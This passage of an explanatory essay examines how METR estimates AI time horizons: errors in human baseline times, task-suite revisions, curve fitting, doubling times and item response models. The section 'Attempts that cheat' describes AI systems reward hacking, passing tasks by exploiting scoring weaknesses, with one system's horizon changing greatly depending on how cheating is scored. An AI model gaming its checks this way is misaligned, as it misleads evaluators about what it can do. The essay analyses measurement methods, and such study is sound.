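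Such estimates can be far off. Korenblit, a data science student who refitted METR's data to account for errors in human times, cites a finding that only about 60% of estimates fall within a factor of three of the measured time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a typical error is a factor of about 3.5.

METR saw a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, whose human times are all estimates. It had baseliners attempt four tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes METR had assigned to such tasks. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took an average of 132 minutes, close to the assigned 120. Six tasks are a small sample, and the annotators had imagined an engineer who already knew the code a little. Still, the estimates were much too low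 for short tasks and about right for long ones. This pattern makes the horizons of weak AI systems too short, so progress looks faster than it was.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that recent horizon estimates are much noisier than those of 2025, partly because the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Cotra's example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

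### Failed attempts

METR drops failed attempts for two reasons. It would need many more baseliners to estimate how the chance of success on each task rises with time spent, and many people fail for reasons that don't apply to AI systems, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or to give up on a hard task and move to one where they expected to earn more. But averaging only the successes underestimates how long tasks take people, especially long tasks, where the success rate is often below 50%.

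Suppose five people would need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours to finish a task. The geometric mean is 4 hours. If the two slowest give up after five hours, METR's method takes the geometric mean of only 1, 2 and 4, which is 2 hours, half the true figure. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, would count each failure as evidence that the task takes that person more than five hours. Fitting a bell curve to the logarithms of the times this way gives about 3.8 hours. Survival analysis assumes that people who quit would not have needed longer than others who were still working at that point. If people quit because they can see that they are far from finished, the estimate is still too short.

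METR also fitted a success curve to the baseliners, as it does for AI systems. The human horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although baseliners could spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because of the pay scheme. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the human curve as its standard. It defines an AI system's horizon as the longest task length at which the system is more reliable than the baseliners, and finds that this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. I would not put much weight on the 1.9-month figure, because it depends on why the baseliners gave up. Also, when the human and AI curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the AI system can greatly change where they cross.

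### Few attempts per task

People differ widely in how fast they work, so three successful completions give only a rough idea of a task's typical time. Suppose a task typically takes 60 minutes and about two thirds of competent people finish within a factor of 2.3 of that, between 26 and 138 minutes. The geometric mean of three people's times will lie between about 37 and 97 minutes in two out of three cases. With 12 people, the range narrows to between about 47 and 76 minutes.

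These errors are independent from task to task, so they largely cancel out across a suite. If 100 tasks each had three successful attempts, the average error over the suite would typically be about 5%. The individual errors still affect the shape of the success curve, because they put some tasks in the wrong place along it.

### Outsiders and insiders

METR compared its baseliners, who are outsiders to a project, with the maintainers of one of its own code repositories on a handful of real problems from that repository. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. For example, adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 93 minutes.

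OpenAI's o1 failed all eight of its attempts at this task. With a horizon of 39 minutes and a slope of 1, METR's formula gives o1 an 89% chance of success on a 5-minute task and a 30% chance on a 93-minute one. Eight straight failures would be practically impossible at 89% and would happen about 6% of the time at 30%. The outsider's time of 93 minutes is therefore the better predictor for this task. Kwa and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the whole set, though it contained only a few problems.

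A horizon of one hour in baseliners' time could correspond to only a few minutes of an insider's work. The gap should be smaller for METR's main suite, because METR chose tasks that need little background knowledge. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* objects that this choice avoids the problem instead of solving it, because most software development requires a lot of context. The essay proposes giving the tasks more context and comparing AI systems with people who know the code.

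### Stronger people on harder tasks

METR tries to match baseliners with suitable tasks, so the strongest people may get the hardest tasks. Dropping failed attempts has a similar effect even without deliberate matching, because the time for a task that most people fail comes from the few who are good enough to finish it.

Suppose the strongest baseliners work twice as fast as typical ones. METR times typical baseliners on the one-hour tasks, but only the strongest on the tasks that would take a typical baseliner 16 hours, so it records those as eight-hour tasks. If AI systems progress from the one-hour tasks to these long tasks in 16 months, their horizon in a typical baseliner's time has doubled four times, or once every 4 months. By METR's records, it has doubled only three times, or once every 5.3 months, so progress looks slower than it is.

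Kwa argues that errors related to task length would not change the doubling time much, because METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in human time. That is about 13 doublings, so an error that removed one doubling at the top would lengthen the doubling time by only about 8%. The argument is sound for the trend since 2019 but weaker for recent progress, which covers only a few doublings. In the example above, the same error lengthened the doubling time by a third. Kwa's note also reports a related concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a systematic error in their estimated times could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

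### How random error flattens the curve

Even errors that average out to zero distort the success curve. Suppose most tasks in a suite take about an hour and a few take 16 hours, and every recorded time is off by a random factor. The tasks with a recorded time of 16 hours will include some shorter ones that baseliners happened to do slowly, so AI systems will succeed on this group more often than on tasks that really take 16 hours. At the short end, some tasks take longer than their recorded times, so AI systems will succeed less often than on tasks that really are that short. Both effects make the fitted curve flatter than the true one. Statisticians call this regression dilution.

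For a straight line, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by

R = variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

where both variances refer here to the logarithms of the times. A logistic curve behaves in roughly the same way. The curve pivots around the average task length of the suite, so a horizon at the average stays where it is, while other horizons move away from it. If the average is one hour and R is 0.8, a true horizon of 4 hours becomes 4^(1/0.8), or about 5.7 hours.

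| True 50% horizon | Fitted 50% horizon when R = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 11 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | about 5 hours 40 minutes |

The gap between the weakest and strongest systems grows from a factor of 16 (four doublings) to a factor of 32 (five doublings), so random error makes progress look faster than it is. Random error also distorts horizons at high success rates. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. If a system has a 50% horizon of one hour, reducing the slope from 1 to 0.8 cuts its 90% horizon from about 7 minutes to about 4.

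The wide range of METR's task lengths reduces the effect of these errors. If the lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 10,000, and three people attempt each task with the spread in times assumed earlier, R is about 0.97. For tasks of 1 to 16 hours alone, R would be about 0.74, or about 0.3 if those tasks had only expert estimates with a typical error of a factor of 3.5. METR tested the effect on its long-run trend by multiplying every human time by a random factor drawn from the actual variation between baseliners. This made little difference, which suggests that the noise already in the data doesn't matter much for that trend.

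### A reanalysis with uncertain human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, checks several of these errors at once. It treats METR's human times as uncertain instead of fixed and carries the uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times. It allows for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and tasks with only an estimated time. AI wrote practically all of the code, which is public.

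The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed attempts | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
| Shift human times by the spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The first change is small next to the uncertainty METR already reports. If the 14% applies on a logarithmic scale, an interval spanning a factor of two in each direction would widen to a factor of 2.2. The essay *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also criticises METR for treating human times as known, and this result suggests that the omission has a real but minor effect. Korenblit likewise found that assuming much larger errors in the estimated times changed little.

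Counting failed attempts matters more, and would raise a five-hour horizon to about 6.4–7.4 hours. If the baseliners as a group are unusually fast or slow, the horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Five hours could then be anywhere from about 2.2 to 11.5 hours for a different group of people.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners took on the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to do so. Such a bias could change the doubling time, so the finding that the doubling time is robust applies only to the errors included in the reanalysis.

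### Witkin's objections to the baseliners

Ten months earlier, Nathan Witkin had argued in *Against the METR graph* that METR's method of collecting human times compromised the whole benchmark. He objected that METR recruited its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks, had only about three successful attempts per task, and paid people by the hour. In his view, times from so few people in one social network cannot represent all software engineers, let alone all humans.

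The objection about recruitment holds for the length of the horizons. Kwa and colleagues say their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, and Kwa's note adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. In the reanalysis, using a group whose speed differs by the typical spread between people changes the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But to measure growth, METR needs a consistent standard more than a representative one, and a group that is faster or slower by the same factor on every task leaves the doubling time unchanged. Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark tells us "almost nothing" about the pace of progress would follow only if the bias changed with task length, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

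The small number of attempts matters less than Witkin suggests, because METR fits its curves to many tasks and doesn't need a precise time for any one of them. Including the uncertainty in the times widened the intervals by only 14%. METR accepts that its data are sparse. A METR author, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, and Kwa's note says that writing tasks and timing people on them were both very expensive.

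Hourly pay could encourage baseliners to work slowly, but the bonuses encourage them to work faster. Witkin reports pay of $50 to $100 an hour plus two bonuses. Baseliners who succeed get half the hourly rate times the average time that all baseliners spent on the task, and the fastest person gets the full rate times that average. At $75 an hour and an average of two hours, these bonuses are $75 and $150. Someone who drags out the task for an extra hour earns $75 more but may lose the $150. Even a baseliner who can't be the fastest would do better to spend that hour on another task, if one is available, because it pays the same rate and offers new bonuses.

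The reanalysis did not test the effect of pay directly. If hourly pay slowed everyone by the same proportion, it would lengthen the horizons without changing their growth rate. METR's account suggests a different problem with the pay scheme, that baseliners gave up on hard tasks too early. That would make the recorded times too short for the tasks with the most failures, whereas Witkin's argument implies that they are too long.

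## What changes when METR changes its tasks or its fitted curve

A horizon depends on the tasks and the shape of the success curve that METR chooses, as well as on human times. METR has changed both the tasks and the curve since its first paper. It enlarged the task suite in January 2026, corrected the fit in March and added much longer tasks in November. The first two changes shifted the horizons of AI systems that had not changed.

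### Time Horizon 1.1

METR calls the January revision Time Horizon 1.1. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, which was too short given how fast AI systems were improving. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the first paper, removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others. It removed or revised tasks mostly because they had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or because a system could easily pass without doing the work.

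| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA tasks | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks | 7 | 5 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more that METR timed people on | 6 | 5 |

The number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number that METR timed people on fell by one. METR also changed the human completion times of 26 tasks that it kept.

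At the same time, METR replaced the software that runs its tests, moving from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five systems on the original tasks in both programs to compare them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, and the changes across the five systems had no consistent direction. Three systems also attempted the new tasks in both programs, and each system's two horizons were within three minutes of each other. Most of the change in the horizons therefore comes from the tasks, and some from random variation between attempts.

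METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 systems that had a horizon on the original suite. Seven of them show the pattern:

| AI system | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
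| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

With the revised set of tasks, METR's estimates fell for older systems and rose for newer ones. All but one of the new estimates lie inside the old 95% intervals, but this is a weak test of consistency, because the intervals describe how estimates could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks here are the same. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Tasks that take humans the same time can differ a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a new batch can be harder than the old one at ten minutes and easier at three hours. Adding more long tasks made the estimates for strong systems more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from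 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

### How few tasks decide a horizon

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, a range that the leading systems' horizons passed through during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours. Six tasks were that long, most of them cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training its systems in cybersecurity. Since the HCAST paper describes every task, a developer could lengthen its system's horizon by training on such contests. This could also happen unintentionally, because developers want their systems to be good at programming and machine learning.

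The author also recalculated the horizons using only each system's overall share of completed tasks and an assumed slope of 0.7. The horizons still grew exponentially, so the author suspects that they add little to plain accuracy. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the exponential trend does not depend on the logistic curve. The employee said the trend arises because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time and systems' overall scores rise by about the same amount each year.

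The suite's human times run from about one second to more than 20 hours, a little over 16 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of a model's horizon adds about one task in 16, or about 6 percentage points of accuracy. Another commenter gave the scores of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as 66%, 70% and 75%. Their horizons on the original suite were 94, 138 and 289 minutes, so a nine-point gain in accuracy corresponded to a threefold longer horizon. The commenter doubted that Claude Opus 4.5 was three times as capable as o3.

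Within a fixed suite, the horizon is close to accuracy expressed in units of time, and human time matters mainly for comparisons across suites. The practical worry is that how much a given gain in accuracy lengthens the horizon depends on how many tasks METR has at each length. The original suite had about 10 tasks per doubling on average, but only about 7 per doubling between one and four hours. Ignoring the weights for related tasks, a system that solved one more task in that range would gain roughly a seventh of a doubling, which lengthens its horizon by about 10%.

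One can test for gaming by leaving out the tasks whose text is public, as Alexander Barry did in a March 2026 METR study. In Time Horizon 1.1, 34 of the 228 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Without the public tasks, most systems' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from four RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%.

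Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems in general, including those in RE-Bench. Barry therefore suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter, not that anyone gamed the suite. Under either explanation, the 12-hour figure depends heavily on a few tasks.

### Near the longest tasks

To find where a success curve crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the system mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. When the system completes most of the long tasks too, the estimate depends on how the curve continues past them. Suppose a system completes 70% of four-hour tasks. The slope of its curve then determines both horizons:

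| Slope of the curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13.4 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 0.6 | 16.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 0.5 | 21.8 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 0.4 | 33.3 hours | 1.0 hour |

Each 0.1 step in the slope lengthens the 50% horizon by more than the previous one, so the upper end of an interval is further from the estimate than the lower end. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes people more than about 30 hours, so in the last row the curve reaches 50% where there are no data.

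The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is also lopsided, running from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. METR's Joel Becker, who remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing one task could have made it 8 or 20. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that the estimate is twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that nobody can tell whether the jump is real or a statistical artefact.

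On 8 May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate is for an early version of the system, and Barry notes that the version Anthropic launched on 7 April seems notably more capable.

Longer tasks would solve the problem, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to attempt one.

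### Attempts that cheat

METR's estimates also depend on how it scores cheating. AI systems sometimes pass a task without doing it as intended, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious attempts, and several people review these and decide whether to change the scores.

How METR scores cheating attempts matters little for most systems, but it decided the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed in June 2026. The system's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The second figure is at least 24 times the first, or about 4.6 doublings. Even if horizons double every 89 days, the fastest rate METR has reported for Time Horizon 1.1, that is more than a year of progress.

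Neither figure is a good measure of what the system can do. Counting every attempt that involved cheating as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the system might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting those attempts as successes gives the system credit for work it did not do. The 270-hour figure is also nine times as long as the longest task. When a system passes nearly every task, the fitted curve is almost flat and reaches 50% at a length far beyond the longest task.

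### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published its next revision on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR estimates that some of the new tasks, known as TH2, would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Others are more open-ended, and several require judgement.

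Longer tasks let METR report horizons it could not measure before. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1. The press accounts are second-hand and give round numbers. Human times for very long tasks are also mostly estimates, so the working-week figure is less certain than the minutes and hours in the first paper.

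The judgement tasks are harder to fit to the scale. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful, though Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls borderline above the bar. Systems from a year earlier were clearly below it. In another task, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results place a system above or below a standard, but the time a person needs to design a good test gives little indication of how far a bad one falls short. Matt Putz, one of the post's contributors, expects that trends on tasks with no automatic check will remain hard to establish.

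### Doubling times and their start dates

METR has published several doubling times for the same series of systems, and they differ mainly in where the trend line starts.

| Tasks | AI systems covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.1, with original estimates for the three oldest systems | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
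| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | Recent leading systems | about 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold |

A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents a constant doubling time. If growth sped up around 2024, a line that starts in 2019 averages a slow period with a fast one and understates the current pace. Starting later avoids this but leaves fewer systems, so a single unusual one can change the slope. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

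Doubling times estimated over short periods are unstable. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for the part of 2025 up to then and 185 days for 2024. In January 2026, with more systems on the same suite, METR reported a doubling time of 109 days for 2024 and 2025 together, shorter than either of Greenblatt's estimates.

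Changing the tasks also changes the estimated doubling time. On the original suite the doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024, so the change to Time Horizon 1.1 made progress look faster in both periods. This is partly because the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320, which widened the gap between them from 5.7 doublings to 6.5 over the 32 months between their releases. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the long-run trend is unaffected by the choice of tasks. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and these three estimates lie so far from the rest that they largely determine the slope of the line.

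Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend line. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, reaching one working month (167 hours) would take 2.7 years if the horizon doubles every 196 days, 1.8 years if it doubles every 131 days and 1.2 years if it doubles every 89 days. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long trend implied. By early March she thought this was much too low.

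The November 2026 update allows a rough check of the three doubling times. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. Over that period, the doubling times predict growth to about 14, 24 and 48 hours. Astra's reported horizon of a working week lies between the last two. The comparison is loose because the two systems attempted different tasks, and the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from just under 3 hours to 12. Still, it counts against using the trend since 2019 to predict the next year or two.

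### A correction and a shared slope

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its program looked for the horizon and slope that made the recorded results most probable, but it also applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to keep estimates from becoming extreme. This one made all the curves a little too flat.

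In the table of slopes above, raising the slope from 0.6 back to 0.7 cuts the invented system's 50% horizon from 16.4 to 13.4 hours and raises its 80% horizon from 1.6 to 1.9 hours. METR's correction likewise lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. It hardly affected systems in the middle of the range, and it raised the 50% horizons of the weakest systems, which a flat curve had made too short.

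Barry then examined the effect of other reasonable choices. In his clearest example, he altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved its results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

The logistic curve causes this odd result. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, it gives a one-minute task a 0.14% chance of failure, so even a few failures on such tasks are very improbable under the model. A slope of 0.6 raises the chance to about 2%, so fitting produces a flatter curve, even though it fits longer tasks less well. A few careless errors on trivial tasks can therefore lengthen a system's estimated 50% horizon.

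Barry tried about a dozen alternatives to METR's fitted curve. Some kept the logistic curve but capped the chance of success at 99.5%, used a single slope for all systems, or changed how strongly unlikely results count. Others used curves with thicker tails or no fixed formula, such as a rolling average of success on tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the system most sensitive to the choice, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most results stayed within METR's wide intervals.

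Barry tested how well each version predicts by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the AI systems' success on the missing family. The logistic curve with a single slope shared by all systems did best on both measures of error. METR's version, which gives each system its own slope, did slightly worse, about as well as the capped curve and several of the alternatives, so the extra parameters did not improve predictions. When he penalised differences between the systems' slopes, predictions kept improving as the penalty grew, and an infinitely large penalty would make all the slopes equal.

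If all systems share one slope, METR's formula becomes a Rasch model in which the logarithm of human time sets the difficulty, and the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every system. Commenters on the essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* were puzzled that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was well above the earlier trend while its 80% horizon stayed close to the trend line. If slopes do not differ between systems, some of that gap is noise in the estimated slopes.

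Barry is least certain about the errors in human times. Counting every task longer than eight hours as eight hours lowers recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. He also used a method called SIMEX, which adds more and more artificial error to the human times, measures how the horizon responds, and extends that relationship back to zero error. The result suggests that horizons at the frontier are about 30% too long, but plausible values range from no change to a 60% reduction. He still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error.

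### Whether growth is speeding up

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, February 2026) examines which curve to fit through METR's horizons. Moss fitted an item response model in which a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of its human time plus a residual, and tried four curves for how the abilities of AI systems change over time. Because ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, a straight line means a constant doubling time, and a quadratic curve means a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

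All four curves fit Time Horizon 1.1 about equally well, but their forecasts separate quickly:

| Assumed path of ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law (free to speed up or slow down) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

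The forecasting group AI Futures associates the 125-year threshold with an automated programmer. Moss's straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's 131 days for systems since 2023. So the data measure the recent pace fairly well but provide very little evidence about whether it will last. A forecast for 2030 depends more on the forecaster's prior beliefs about the shape of the curve than on METR's results.

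A METR researcher replied that results go back to 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss added the older systems and found that the four curves still scored about the same. He also found that the data bend around the time of the first systems in Time Horizon 1.1, and that none of the smooth curves follows this bend well. Such a bend would explain why the doubling time depends so much on the start date.

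### The 80% horizon

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. His argument depends on the difference between having an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length and having an 80% chance on a task chosen at random from all tasks of that length.

Suppose a system has a slope of 1 and succeeds 50% of the time on typical one-hour tasks. It then succeeds 80% of the time on typical 15-minute tasks. Now suppose half the tasks of any given length are as hard as typical tasks four times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks a quarter as long. The system succeeds on 50% of the harder 15-minute tasks and 94% of the easier ones, which averages 72%. Its average reaches 80% only when tasks are about 8.6 minutes long. If the factor were 22 instead of 4, they would have to be less than 2 minutes long. The length at which the system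 succeeds 50% of the time is one hour for both typical and randomly chosen tasks, because the effects of the harder and easier halves cancel exactly.

Using the random-task definition, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's estimate of about 15 minutes. He considers this the definition that matters in practice because people rarely know whether a task they hand over is typical.

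METR's researchers accepted the distinction but not the conclusion. METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of each length, so the hard tasks already pull the average down and flatten the curve. Its 80% horizon is therefore closer to the random-task definition, and Moss withdrew his description of it as the typical-task horizon. A statistician who works with METR attributed the remaining gap to Moss's residuals. Moss used one spread for all tasks, including those whose human times are guesses, so errors in the guesses count as differences in difficulty. The statistician's own model calculates horizons using only timed tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent systems are about twice METR's.

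Estimates of Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon are about 5 minutes under Moss's random-task definition, 42 minutes from METR and 110 minutes under Moss's typical-task definition. The 50% estimates differ far less, so claims about what AI can do reliably depend much more on the statistical model than claims about what it can do half the time.

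## An explanatory item response model fitted to METR's tasks

METR's formula and Moss's item response model give different 80% horizons, but both assume that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one second to two or from eight hours to sixteen. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1 with a conversion function that can bend. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

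### From a straight line to a curve

Their starting point, the baseline, is METR's success curve with one slope for all systems:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂ t

Here t is the task's human time, α is the AI system's ability, and β is the difficulty that each doubling of human time adds. The log-odds are zero when log₂ t equals α/β, so that ratio is the base-2 logarithm of the 50% horizon. Barry's tests for METR had already favoured a shared slope, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this. The baseline beat METR's original version, which has a separate slope for each system, on 11 of their 12 measures.

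Model 1 replaces the logarithm of human time with a function of it:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The conversion function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that never decreases and is made of short polynomial pieces. The data determine its shape, so it can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others. If f is a straight line, Model 1 reduces to the baseline. As in other item response models, the analyst has to fix the scale by convention.

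METR (2026) gave a shortage of tasks as a reason for not fitting more flexible curves. Model 1 avoids this problem by using the same f for all 26 systems. One system's results on ten-minute tasks help determine the curve for every other system, and each new system adds only one parameter, its ability.

Model 2 is the explanatory item response model, in which human time and task family predict a task's difficulty without fixing it completely. It gives every task a difficulty θ of its own:

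log-odds of success = α − β × θ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task residual

The first term is the difficulty of a typical task of that human time. The family effect is shared by all tasks in a family, for example if crosswords are generally harder for AI than their human time would suggest. The task residual is the remaining difference in difficulty specific to one task. Suppose f is 6 for one-hour tasks, crosswords are 0.8 harder than typical tasks of the same human time, and one one-hour crossword is 0.3 easier than other one-hour crosswords. Its θ is then 6.5. With β equal to 1, a system of ability 6 has log-odds of −0.5 on this puzzle, or a 38% chance of success, compared with 50% under the baseline.

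Both extra terms are drawn from normal distributions whose widths can vary with human time, so ten-minute tasks may scatter more or less widely around f than ten-hour tasks. As a rule of thumb, METR weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n. Model 2 instead estimates from the data how much the tasks in a family have in common.

A new task's family effect and residual are unknown, so Nguyen and Fithian get a success curve from Model 2 by averaging the chance of success over both bell curves, as if drawing a new task from a new family. This is the random-task definition of the horizon that Moss recommended. It lowers the 80% horizon and leaves the 50% horizon at the human time for which f equals α/β.

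### Why repeated runs agree so often

METR runs each system several times on every task, currently six times according to METR's page on its horizons. Its formula treats the runs as independent, with a probability of success that depends only on the system and the task's human time. In the data, 83% of these sets of repeated runs are either all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% we would expect if the formula's assumption held and the baseline's fitted probabilities were correct.

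The mismatch is clearest near a system's horizon. If each run has a 50% chance of success, six independent runs all have the same result only 3% of the time, or 5% of the time if the chance is 60%. But GPT-5's runs all had the same result on about two thirds of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon.

Runs can agree for two reasons. A task may be harder or easier for every system than expected from its human time, which Model 2 captures in the family effect and the residual. Or the task may suit one system in particular, perhaps because that system's training covered the software involved. Model 2 allows for this with a correlation ρ between runs of the same system on the same task, beyond what the task's difficulty explains. The 60% figure accounts for neither cause, so comparing it with 83% does not show how much each contributes to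 the difference.

If n runs have a correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. Barry included a correlation of 0.1 in one of his alternative fits for METR, which makes six runs equivalent to four independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, six runs would be equivalent to only 1.7 independent runs, and at a correlation of 1, to a single run.

METR's formula can therefore give too much weight to repeated failures. Suppose the curve gives a system a 98% chance on an easy task and the system fails all six runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of this is about six in 100 billion, and the fitting procedure will flatten the curve a lot to make it more likely. If the runs always succeed or fail together, the probability is 2%, which is unremarkable in a suite of 228 tasks. However, Nguyen and Fithian point out that a model can be wrong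 about the dependence between runs and still estimate the average chance of success well. METR's uncertainty intervals are also less affected than its formula might suggest, because the bootstrap resamples whole families and tasks as well as single attempts.

### A test on unseen families

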